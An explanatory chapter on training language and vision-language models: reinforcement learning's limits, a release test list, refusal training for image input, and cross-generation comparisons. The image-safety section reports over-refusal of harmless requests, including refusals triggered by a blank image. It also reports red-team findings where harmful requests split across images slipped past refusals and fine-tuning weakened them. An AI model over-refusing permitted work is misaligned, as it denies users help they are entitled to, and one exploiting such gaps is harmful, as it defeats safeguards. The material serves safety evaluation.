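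The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can solve fewer of the problems even with many tries. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this kind of reversal across several model families, sizes and training algorithms. The trained models did better with few tries, but the pre-trained models equalled or overtook them with many. The paper concludes that all the trained models' reasoning paths were already in the pre-trained ones. A plausible mechanism is that the model gets no training signal when every sampled answer is wrong, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains.

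However, pass@k can overstate what the pre-trained model can do when k is high. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including it. Pass@k is more convincing when a lucky guess is nearly impossible, as with computer programs that must pass many tests.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model abilities it did not already have. It used a family of artificial programming puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model could not solve in 128 tries. The model solved them all after reinforcement learning in stages, with 742 puzzles used for training and 100 for testing. If 128 tries on each of 100 puzzles all fail, the average chance of success per try is probably below 0.03%, so it is a stretch to call the ability "already present". Training in stages can provide a reward signal even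 when the model never solves a whole puzzle, for instance by first rewarding programs that pass some of the tests. The starting model had already been post-trained, so this is not a comparison with a purely pre-trained model.

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a similar result for images. After training on artificial spatial tasks, vision-language models solved cases where the starting model had found effectively no valid solutions, however often it tried. The skill carried over to two benchmarks with more realistic maps, although the level of difficulty the models could handle was not exactly the same.

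Both results make sense if training improves the individual steps of a solution. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes a ten-step solution in 0.6% of tries. If training raises the per-step rate to 95%, the model completes the solution in 60% of tries. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that practice on simple subtasks can produce long chains of reasoning that the starting model did not have. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) suggests it is less clear whether training can also teach a wholly new step.

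According to some theoretical arguments, training cannot produce an answer to which the starting model gives a probability of exactly zero. But softmax gives every possible text some probability, so in practice the limit is how many samples a developer can draw. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that apparently conflicting results often reflect how well the starting model already suits the task. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that a model's abilities can shrink at some stages of training and expand at others.

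The main effect of ordinary reinforcement learning is probably to make a model reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. Training that starts with easier tasks and builds up to harder ones can produce what a user would reasonably call a new ability. There is much weaker evidence that preference training on chat answers produces new abilities.

### A before-and-after test list

To find what caused a change, a developer should compare the model with the version from just before the training stage being tested. To decide whether to release the model, the developer should compare it with the one people are using now. The limits in the last column are suggestions, but the developer should set limits before seeing the results because, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows, good user ratings can easily outweigh a vague doubt.

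| Measure | Expected change from feedback training | Result that should stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on exams, with solved examples in the prompt | Little or none | A drop beyond the margin of error in a subject that users rely on |
| Truthfulness on common misconceptions | Better | Any clear drop |
| Calibration error, measured where the product uses confidence | Worse, unless training corrects for it | Answers with 90% confidence are right less than 80% of the time |
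| Correct answers given up when a user objects | Varies between models | A higher rate than in the current model, even if users prefer the new one |
| Correct statements about an image given up when a user contradicts them | Varies between models | The same, or a result that barely changes when the image is missing |
| Difference in feedback on the same text when the user claims to like or dislike it | Possibly larger | A clearly larger difference than in the current model |
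| Different usable answers in ten tries | Fewer | A clear drop on tasks such as brainstorming or fiction |
| Win rate at equal length and formatting | Above 50% | No advantage left after the correction |
| Problems solved in one try and in 100 tries | The first rises, the second may fall | A drop in the second, if the product picks from many tries |
| Hands-on testing by experts | No new complaints | Several testers notice the same fault, even if every score looks good |

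## Refusals and safety training when the input is an image

A model can refuse a harmful request in text and still answer it when part of the request is in a picture. It can also refuse an ordinary question just because a picture came with it. Text-only safety tests detect neither problem.

### One caption, two photographs

Suppose a user uploads a photo and asks for a cheerful post to go with the caption "One last look at the view". If the photo shows packed suitcases on a hotel balcony, the model should write the post. If it shows the user's feet on the wrong side of a bridge railing, the model should respond with concern and offer help. The words are identical, so no rule based on the text alone can separate the two cases. The bridge photo isn't conclusive by itself either, since a maintenance worker might take one, so the model has to consider the photo and the caption together to recognize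 the danger.

Feedback training on text makes a model more likely to refuse after certain patterns of words. An image enters the model as visual tokens, whose vectors may not resemble those of words describing the same content. Whether a refusal carries over to images depends on how closely earlier training aligned the two sets of vectors. The model also has to recognize the relevant detail in the image. It may have learned from text that standing outside a bridge railing is dangerous, but still fail to detect which side of the railing a person is standing on.

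*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) is a benchmark for cases where the text and the image are each harmless but together lead to an unsafe answer. OpenAI had trained against such combinations a year earlier.

### GPT-4V in 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a report on the model's risks and safety tests, was the first detailed public account of safety work on image input. GPT-4V refused disallowed text requests about as well as the underlying language model, so OpenAI could concentrate on images.

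OpenAI added multimodal examples to GPT-4V's post-training. For requests for illicit advice, it took its existing text-only examples and replaced the most harmful phrases with pictures. People then removed the examples that no longer made sense. For unsupported inferences about people, it used prompts from red teamers, outside experts who look for failures. One example pairs a photo of a person with a question about their personality type, and the desired answer is a short refusal.

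| Request | Refused | Refusals in the desired style, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit advice | 97.2% | 44.4% | 72.2% |
| Unsupported inference about a person | 100% | 7.5% | 50% |
| Identifying a person | More than 98% | Not reported | Not reported |

The before-and-after figures measure the style of the model's refusals, not how often it refused. OpenAI counted only concise refusals as correct in style, and half of the refusals to make inferences about people still did not meet that standard after training.

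OpenAI acknowledged that these refusals have drawbacks. Blind and low-vision people who tested GPT-4V in an app called Be My AI repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, including their relatives' and their own. OpenAI was working on a way to describe faces without naming anyone. It also called the model's refusals to make inferences about people conservative. A photo usually doesn't show someone's job, but it may if she is wearing a firefighter's uniform next to a fire engine. OpenAI didn't report how often the model refused harmless questions, so the 100% in the table could include many unnecessary refusals of this sort.

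Refusal training doesn't help when the model misreads an image. Medically trained red teamers found that GPT-4V sometimes answered the same question about a scan correctly and sometimes incorrectly. It could also confuse left and right, because the right side of a scan normally shows the patient's left. OpenAI concluded that the model was unfit for any medical use.

Red teamers also found that GPT-4V usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but was less consistent when the group appeared only as a symbol in a picture. For one medieval cross, it gave the historical meaning and missed the modern use by hate groups. OpenAI does not report how often such failures occurred, but one would expect them if the model learned to refuse mainly from words.

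### Image tests since 2025

In 2025, OpenAI introduced a standard test for image input alongside ChatGPT agent, a product that can operate a computer. The test uses disallowed requests that combine text and images, and measures the share of responses that do not violate OpenAI's policies. The table combines results from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

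| Category | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.2% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.1% |
| Extremism | 98.4% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| Self-harm | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Erotic content | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.7% |

GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 in all four categories, but OpenAI says the declines are not statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra generally outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same test, apart from an insignificant decline on hate.

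With scores this close to 100%, the test can no longer show much difference between models. It also can't detect over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. Astra's card reports fewer unnecessary refusals than for earlier models, but gives no separate result for images. The 2025 version of the test also covered illicit behaviour and attack planning. OpenAI later dropped these two categories because its general tests of disallowed content cover those harms, but it doesn't say whether the general tests include images.

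Google reports safety results as changes from one model to the next. In 2025, according to *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*, Gemini 2.5 Flash did 4.1% worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on text safety and 9.6% worse on safety with image input. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, lists a 0.33% change in image safety from the previous model. These relative figures can show that image safety has declined more than text safety, but not how often a model gives unsafe answers.

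Outside tests can be much harder. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models from several developers in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL*. According to the project's website, XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, GPT-5.2 did best on the image benchmarks, responding safely in 92.14% of cases. The models did well on inputs that are harmless separately but harmful together, so current models would probably get the bridge photo right. They did much worse on memes whose harm depends on cultural background, scoring as low as 44%.

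### How visual fine-tuning weakens refusals

System cards can't show which stage of training weakened or strengthened a refusal. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, 2024) compared open vision-language models with the language models they were built from. The researchers gave both the same text without any image, so any difference had to come from the training in between. One test, XSTest, has 200 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones that sound risky, such as how to shoot a photo. The researchers counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as compliance.

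| Model | Harmful questions answered | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, the original language model | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, after visual fine-tuning | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, trained without the harmful examples | 22.5% | 83.1% |

Visual fine-tuning made the model answer more questions of both kinds. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, can separate a change in willingness to refuse from a loss of the ability to tell the two kinds apart. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F the share of harmless ones. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

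Separation: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Threshold: c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

A higher d′ means refusals distinguish better between harmful and harmless requests, and a higher c means the model refuses less overall. Vicuna refused 90.5% of the harmful questions and 26.0% of the harmless ones, for a d′ of 1.95 and a c of −0.33. LLaVA-1.5 has a d′ of 1.98 and a c of 0.36, so it distinguished the questions about as well as Vicuna, but its threshold for refusing was much higher. The 13-billion-parameter versions show the same pattern, with a d′ of 2.28 for Vicuna and 2.33 for LLaVA-1.5.

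Harmful examples in LLaVA's fine-tuning data explain part of the weakening in refusals. A safety classifier flagged 247 such examples, though it probably missed some, and removing them only partly restored refusals. The rest of the weakening may have little to do with images. The data also included ordinary text conversations, and Zong and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on a small amount of text weakened refusals. Separating the effect of images from that of text would require a version fine-tuned on text alone.

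*Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024) examined three vision-language models, each built on a different language model, and found all three more prone to harmful answers after visual instruction tuning. But GPT-4V still refused harmful text prompts, so the loss of refusals is avoidable. OpenAI had applied RLHF after training on images, whereas the open models' developers fine-tuned language models that had already learned to refuse.

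### Safety data with and without images

To repair the damage, Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a set of about 3,000 training examples with 2,000 images. Each harmful image has one request, which the example answer declines with an explanation. Each harmless image has two requests, one harmless and one harmful, so the model can't use the image alone to decide whether to refuse. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on either VLGuard or an existing text-only safety dataset, adding the same 5,000 ordinary examples to each. The table shows how often each version complied.

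| Added safety data | Harmful text requests | Harmful requests about harmless images | Harmful images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 87.5% | 72.6% |
| Text only | 0% | 85.1% | 56.6% |
| VLGuard | 0% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Training on text-only data eliminated the model's compliance with harmful text but barely reduced its compliance with harmful requests about harmless images. It helped somewhat with harmful images, although the paper describes it as failing on both kinds of images. VLGuard's results were near-perfect partly because its training and test examples came from the same image collections and were generated by the same procedure. But when the researchers left all examples about privacy out of the training data, the model still refused every harmful image in that category, so it had learned more than a list of topics to refuse.

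Safety data alone caused severe over-refusal. After training only on VLGuard, the model answered none of XSTest's harmful questions and only 41.6% of the harmless ones. With the 5,000 ordinary examples added, it answered 6.0% of the harmful questions and 80.8% of the harmless ones, better than the original Vicuna on both counts. Ordinary examples without images worked almost as well, at 8.5% and 81.1%, so only the safety examples needed images in this experiment.

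### Preference data and a limit on harm

Preference training can teach a model to give a warning with useful advice rather than a bare refusal. SPA-VL (2024) is a large dataset of preference pairs for potentially harmful questions about images, suitable for DPO or PPO. Its developers report that training on it made open models less harmful and more helpful, without a significant loss of general ability.

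With a single preference label, however, labellers have to weigh helpfulness and harm against each other, and the reward model can't recover how they did so. Safe RLHF-V, from 2025, collects separate labels for the two. One model learns a reward r for helpfulness and another learns a cost k for harm, and training solves a constrained problem:

Maximise the average of r(x, y), while keeping the average of k(x, y) at or below a limit d

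Here x is the prompt with its image and y is the answer. In practice, the policy maximises r − λk, and the training program raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Suppose a reckless answer has a reward of 2.0 and a cost of 1.0, a careful answer has 1.5 and −0.5, and a refusal has 0.2 and −1.0. With λ at 0.1, the reckless answer scores highest, at 1.9. With λ at 1, the careful answer scores highest, at 2.0. With λ at 5, the refusal scores highest, at 5.2, so the model would over-refuse until λ came down.

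Safe RLHF-V reports gains in both safety and helpfulness. GPT-4's rule-based rewards had a similar purpose, since they also rewarded the policy for answering safe prompts. But because Safe RLHF-V limits average harm, many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. The method also depends on a cost model that can detect the harm in the image. If that model can't detect which side of a railing a person's feet are on, adjusting λ, the weight on the cost, won't help.

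### Refusing because there is an image

Adding even a blank image to a request can change how readily a model refuses it. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, making 22 settings in total. They sent each model 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, each with and without a plain white image. None of the requests mentioned an image.

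The white picture clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making models stricter in 10 and looser in 7. The table shows refusal rates for some of the larger shifts.

| Model | Harmless, text only | Harmless, blank image | Harmful, text only | Harmful, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B Instruct | 40.0% | 74.1% | 90.1% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct | 50.3% | 77.6% | 96.9% | 98.5% |
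| Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking | 50.8% | 27.8% | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, harmful examples removed | 20.9% | 4.8% | 61.8% | 29.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, with VLGuard | 56.8% | 71.9% | 87.2% | 95.4% |

Everyday photographs had nearly the same effect as the blank image. Neutral text of the same length did not reproduce that effect in 11 of the 15 settings where the researchers could make the comparison. In all 22 settings, the gap between harmful and harmless requests without an image was larger than any change the blank image caused. The text therefore still matters most, and the image makes the model more or less likely to refuse. Zhang and colleagues, however, say that their results refute an earlier conclusion that refusal depends primarily on the text.

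In most settings the image came after the request, so the attention mask prevented it from affecting the request's vectors. The image's effect must therefore arise later, as the model prepares its answer. Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct refused 82 of 100 harmless requests with an image and 46 with text alone. When the researchers stopped later positions from attending to the image, refusals fell to 55, close to the text-only level. They also measured the average change that the image made to the vector at the last input position. Adding this change to requests without an image raised refusals from 44 to 65, while a random change of the same size had no clear effect.

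The direction of the shift probably depends on post-training, since the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL 8B moved in opposite directions. Results from the two LLaVA models also suggest this. Two-thirds of VLGuard's examples end in a refusal, and every one includes an image, so the model may have learned to refuse more readily whenever there is an image. VLGuard also seems to cause more refusals of harmless requests here than in its developers' tests. The version with VLGuard mixed into its training refused 17.6% of XSTest's harmless questions, but 56.8% of the harmless requests in this larger, harder set, even without an image.

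Paired tests can also keep the words fixed and change the picture. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) always asks the model to describe an image containing either a harmful or a harmless written instruction, and repeats the test with slightly altered images to check for consistency. A developer could combine this with the blank-image test by sending the caption about the view with no picture, then with a plain white picture, the balcony photo and the bridge photo in turn. A model that refuses to write the post for both photos may be responding to the railing, the height or just the presence of an image. If it also refuses with the white picture but not with the caption alone, the presence of an image is the likely cause, and training on more examples of dangerous photographs would probably make the problem worse.

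## Comparing training methods across model generations

The tests with a white picture could show the picture's effect because nothing else in the request changed. When a developer reports that a new training method improved its latest model, the evidence is rarely as clear, because the developer has usually also changed the model's size, data, input design and post-training since the previous one.

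### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence for a method comes from a controlled ablation, in which a developer trains the same model twice with one difference. Chen and colleagues came close to this when they trained models of each size with and without a vision encoder on the same data. Ablations can still mislead because developers usually run them on small models, often only once per setting, and the effect may shrink or disappear at full size.

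The next best evidence comes from comparing one model before and after a training stage. Size and pre-training stay the same, so they can't explain a difference. But a stage combines data, rewards and extra computation, and a different kind of extra training might have helped as much. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning with simulated tools raised Nemotron 3.5 Bolt's score on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, from 48 to about 56. NVIDIA built the simulation for this kind of task, so the gain is little evidence about other abilities. The choice of measure also mattered. With further training, the model met more of each task's requirements, but the official score stopped rising because it counts a task as passed only above a 75% threshold.

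Comparing one model generation with the next gives weak evidence about a training method, although it is often the comparison a customer needs. Suppose an old model scores 60, and a larger model trained with a new method scores 72. If the larger model would have scored 66 with the old method, and the old model 63 with the new one, the method adds 3 points at the old size and 6 at the new size. But the two published scores are equally consistent with the method adding nothing and the larger size accounting for the whole gain. To test every combination of five changes like these, a developer would have to train 2⁵ = 32 models.

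Some combinations of training method and architecture would make little sense. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) argues that training strategy depends on architecture, because the way a model combines images with text affects which parts developers freeze, how they set learning rates and when they introduce each kind of data.

Scaling curves provide a baseline that takes less computing to produce. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code from models trained the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing, using the same kind of curve as Chen and colleagues. A developer can use such a curve for an old recipe to estimate how much computing that recipe would need to match a new model. If the old recipe would need 5 × 10²⁴ operations and the new one used 2 × 10²⁴, the new recipe is 2.5 times as efficient.

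*Kimi K3* (2026) describes an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters and reports that its overall scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2. This measure accounts for the larger training budget, but Moonshot AI credits the gain to the new architecture, training recipe and data together.

### GPT-4 against GPT-3.5

OpenAI tested GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4, one with image input and one without, on the same exams. These are some of the scores:

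| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 without vision | GPT-4 with vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE quantitative (graduate admissions, maximum 170) | 147 | 157 | 163 |
| GRE verbal (maximum 170) | 154 | 165 | 169 |
| Bar exam (maximum 400) | 213 | 298 | 298 |
| Medical knowledge | 53% | 75% | 75% |
| Chemistry olympiad, local round (maximum 60) | 24 | 38 | 36 |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics, maximum 150) | 36 | 36 | 30 |
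| AMC 12 (school mathematics, maximum 150) | 30 | 48 | 60 |

On the quantitative GRE, GPT-4 scored 10 points higher than GPT-3.5 without image input and 16 points higher with it. On the bar exam, it scored 85 points higher with or without image input. Of the 34 GPT-4 results OpenAI lists, 7 were higher with vision, 2 were lower and 25 were the same. However, 13 of the unchanged results are from AP exams, which have only five grades and so hide small differences.

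The drop on AMC 10 looks odd but may amount to only one question. The contest has 25 multiple-choice questions worth six points each, so if GPT-4 answered them all, it got six right without vision and five with it. Random guessing among five options would also average five correct answers. The gain on AMC 12 amounts to two questions, although it moved GPT-4 from between the 19th and 40th percentiles to between the 45th and 66th.

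The verbal GRE is a useful check because it tests vocabulary and reading and should rarely require images. The version with vision still scored four points higher. Scores may vary by a few points from run to run, or the two versions may differ in more than their access to images. Either way, the six-point difference on the quantitative part is weak evidence that vision helps.

The larger gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without vision could come from size, data, computing or post-training. RLHF probably contributed little, since GPT-4's average on multiple-choice exams was almost the same before and after it. Before RLHF, GPT-4 already scored 86.4% on MMLU, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. This suggests that the gap came mainly from pre-training, but OpenAI withheld the details needed to tell which part of pre-training made the difference.

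GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems, and GPT-3.5 scored 57.1%. However, OpenAI disclosed that it had included some of the benchmark's training questions in GPT-4's pre-training data, so GPT-4's score partly reflects training on very similar problems.

OpenAI also had labellers compare responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT and its API. The labellers preferred GPT-4's response on 70.2% of the prompts. They didn't know which model had written which response, and OpenAI randomised the order. The sampling error is about 1.2 percentage points, so the preference is well established. Vision is unlikely to explain it, because GPT-3.5 accepts only text. But the labellers may have preferred GPT-4 for its knowledge, its reasoning, or a style that it learned from newer feedback data.

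OpenAI had removed prompts with disallowed or sensitive content from that comparison. In a separate test, it found that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. This figure is relative, so it could describe a fall from 50% to 9% or from 10% to 1.8%. GPT-4 was trained with new safety data and rule-based rewards, but its greater capability may also have helped it recognise harmful requests. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have had to run the same test on a version of GPT-4 with the older safety training.

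### Changes around the model

In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) point out that comparisons have become harder because later GPT products include more than one model. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. Changing the router can therefore raise or lower the system's score without any new training.

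Safeguards can also keep progress in training from showing up in a model's scores. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have identical parameters, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers that guard against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic reports that where these classifiers trigger, Fable 5 scores about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8.

Access to tools can affect a model's score more than a new generation does. In its launch post for Kimi K3, Kimi (2026) gives results with and without the use of Python. On ZeroBench, a very hard set of questions about images, the model solved 23% within five tries without Python and 41% with it. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with pictures, Python raised the score only from 81.6% to 83.4%. Comparing the 41% on ZeroBench with an older model's score without tools would be misleading.

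Tests also change between model generations. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the model's safety scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets have changed. It also corrected Astra's health scores less than three weeks after publication because it had set up the test wrongly. Scores that a developer measured together under the same conditions are safer to compare than scores collected from several release documents.

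### Four families side by side

The table summarises how four developers' methods changed. "Withheld" means the developer declined to publish the information, and a dash means it cannot be determined from the developer's summary of the model.

| Model | Input design | Data schedule | Fine-tuning | Source of feedback | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Text only | 300 billion text tokens | None | None | Performs many tasks from examples in the prompt |
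| InstructGPT (2022) | Text only | As GPT-3 | About 13,000 prompts | Human rankings | Preferred to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Text and images, method withheld | Withheld | Withheld | People and rule-based AI classifiers | Preferred to GPT-3.5 on 70.2% of prompts |
| GPT-4o (2024) | One network for text, images and sound | Joint | — | Later included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Answers speech almost as fast as a person |
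| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Text, images, sound and video, partly as transcripts | Over 10 trillion text tokens and 1 billion images, order not given | Data partly from earlier GPT models | Reinforcement learning, reward sources not given | About half as many serious misbehaviour flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated coding work |
| Qwen-VL (2023) | Encoder and 256 learned queries | Finished text model, then image-text pairs | About 350,000 examples | None | Led open models of similar size on questions about images |
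| Qwen3-VL (2025) | Encoder, with vectors from several depths | Finished text model, then about 2 trillion mixed tokens | About 1.2 million examples | Answer keys, rules and AI judges | Largest model beats its text-only counterpart on most language tests |
| Qwen3.5-Omni (2026) | Text, images, sound and video | Joint | — | — | Keeps the text and image abilities of Qwen models of the same size |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | Frozen encoder | Text and images mixed | Imitation of a larger model | Human feedback, code tests and known answers | Baseline for Gemma 4 |
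| Gemma 4 (2026) | Frozen encoders, none in the 12B model | Text, code and images mixed, with sound for three models | Similar, with written reasoning | Described only as similar to Gemma 3 | 89.2% on a mathematics contest, up from 20.8% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Text only | About 15 trillion text tokens | Text | Answer keys and the model's own judgments | Baseline for K2.5 and K3 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Encoder that also handles video | Late K2 checkpoint, then about 15 trillion mixed tokens | Text only | Answer keys and AI judges | Text scores about 2 points higher after visual reinforcement learning |
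| Kimi K3 (2026) | Encoder trained from scratch | Joint | Imitation, then merging of specialist models | Reinforcement learning on general, coding and agent tasks | About 2.5 times K2's scaling efficiency |

The last column contains all three grades of evidence. The Kimi K2.5 result comes from comparing one model before and after a training stage. Most of the others come from comparing whole models, so they can't show which entry in the row caused the difference.

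### From added vision to joint training

Qwen-VL's developers attached an image encoder to a finished text model and first trained only the encoder and the new parts. Later developers gave joint training a much larger role. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes "native" training across text, images and sound, and reports that the model performed about as well on text and images as other Qwen models of its size. That suggests adding sound did little harm, but it doesn't show that joint training works better than the older schedule.

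The word "native" is a poor guide to a model's training schedule. Google calls all the Gemma 4 models natively multimodal, although four of the five have encoders that stayed frozen during pre-training. Comparing the encoder-free 12B model with the 26B and 31B models isn't an ablation, because the 12B model is also smaller and, unlike them, was trained on data that included sound.

Kimi K3 provides more direct evidence on whether a vision encoder should first learn to match images with captions, as the encoder in earlier Kimi models did. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's study notes on Moonshot AI's technical report, explains that the company instead trained the new encoder from scratch to help predict the next token. In joint training, the caption-trained encoder had larger and less stable updates, and the new one did equally well on visual tests. Training on captions first may therefore be unnecessary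 at this scale. This may not hold for developers with less data, and in experiments by Ge and colleagues, a caption-trained encoder had a large early advantage in reading documents.

Nemotron 3.5 Bolt is an exception to the trend because its encoder was reattached. A developer who already has a language model and an encoder can reconnect them with much less compute than another joint training run would take.

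### From human rankings to mixed rewards

InstructGPT's feedback came from human rankings alone, while GPT-4's came partly from AI classifiers. For Gemma 3, Google combined reward models trained on human feedback with the results of running code and with known answers to mathematics problems. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL were also trained on a mix of rewards.

People are still involved in training, but the name of a method no longer indicates how much they contribute. NVIDIA calls one stage of Nemotron 3.5 Bolt's training RLHF, although a generative reward model produced the scores and also penalised long reasoning. That stage has little in common with InstructGPT's procedure beyond the general idea.

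Kimi K3 was also trained on feedback from specialist models. According to Diogenes, Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train nine specialists for different subjects and amounts of reasoning, then combined their abilities in one model through on-policy distillation. In this method, the model being trained writes an answer and learns to match the probabilities a specialist assigns to each token, so it gets a signal at every token instead of one reward at the end. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* describes this method as an emerging stage after reinforcement learning.

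### From short answers to trained reasoning

InstructGPT usually answered straight away. Reinforcement learning has trained many current models to write out their reasoning first. The change was gradual. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) compared Kimi K2 only with other models running without extended reasoning, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a reasoning step the same year. Kimi K3 launched with its highest reasoning effort as the default.

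Gemma shows how this change complicates comparisons. Google describes Gemma 4's pre-training and post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with the optional "thinking" mode as a significant difference. These scores are from the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*:

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 2.3B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (AIME 2026) | 20.8 | 37.5 | 89.2 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU Pro) | 67.6 | 60.0 | 85.2 |
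| University-level questions with pictures (MMMU Pro) | 49.7 | 44.2 | 76.9 |
| Long texts (RULER, 128,000 tokens) | 66.0 | 70.4 | 96.4 |

Size can't explain the progress in mathematics, since even the smallest Gemma 4 model beat a Gemma 3 model more than ten times as large. The small model did worse than the larger one on MMLU Pro, which requires more knowledge. This pattern would be expected if trained reasoning caused much of the improvement. But the 31B model also gained 30 points on long texts, which Google tested with thinking turned off, so other changes, such as Gemma 4's new position codes, must have helped too.

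The rise in AIME score from 20.8 to 89.2 combines the effects of better training and more computation per answer. The most informative missing number is Gemma 4's score with thinking turned off, which would show how well the model does without thousands of extra tokens.

Human ratings rose less dramatically. On Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers, Gemma 3 27B had a rating of 1366 and Gemma 4 31B had 1451. Arena's ratings are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale, and a gap of Δ points corresponds to this chance of winning a comparison:

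P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

A gap of 85 points corresponds to a 62% chance of winning a comparison. GPT-4's 70.2% win rate against GPT-3.5 would correspond to a gap of about 149 points, although the judges and prompts were different. Many everyday requests don't need contest mathematics, so a model can improve hugely on AIME but only moderately in these comparisons.

Google also reports that adding fine-tuning examples that encourage the model to attribute information to its context, to hedge and to refuse improved its factual accuracy without lowering other scores. An ablation could support this claim, but the technical report gives no figures for it.

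### What the closed laboratories disclose

Afridi and colleagues observe that OpenAI's models have spread into more uses while the company has shared less research detail about them. For GPT-3, OpenAI published the parameter count, data mix and amount of compute. The GPT-6 Astra system card, from September 2026, has three short paragraphs on data and training. According to these, OpenAI filtered diverse datasets and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering.

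OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, reports that Astra trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video. These are the highest ranges on the form, so the actual amounts could be far larger. Astra trained on at least 33 times as much text as GPT-3. The sources include Common Crawl, material from partners, work by hired professionals, and conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings.

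OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work together. The system card likewise attributes better alignment to changes ranging from the pre-training data to the grading of answers. An outsider can't tell how much any of these changes contributed. Neither document gives Astra's size, the amount of computing used, the proportions and order of the data, the reinforcement learning algorithm, or who or what supplied the rewards.

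Anthropic describes the training data for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a proprietary mix of public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Its *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again presents one model with two levels of safeguards. Google's Gemma team listed the size of every open model in its Arena comparison but had to leave the entry for Claude Fable 5 blank. Anthropic's research papers can be more useful for judging a method. *Teaching Claude Why*, for example, compares several training datasets on the same older model.

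Google discloses much more about Gemma than about Gemini. For Gemma 4, it published the architecture, the encoder sizes and the number of chips used in training, but not the number of training tokens or the sources of reward. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind says it included more essential information than in earlier cards. The cards are still brief by design. Google DeepMind's index *Model cards*, which lists the October 2026 card for Gemini 4 Argon, calls them "simple, structured overviews".

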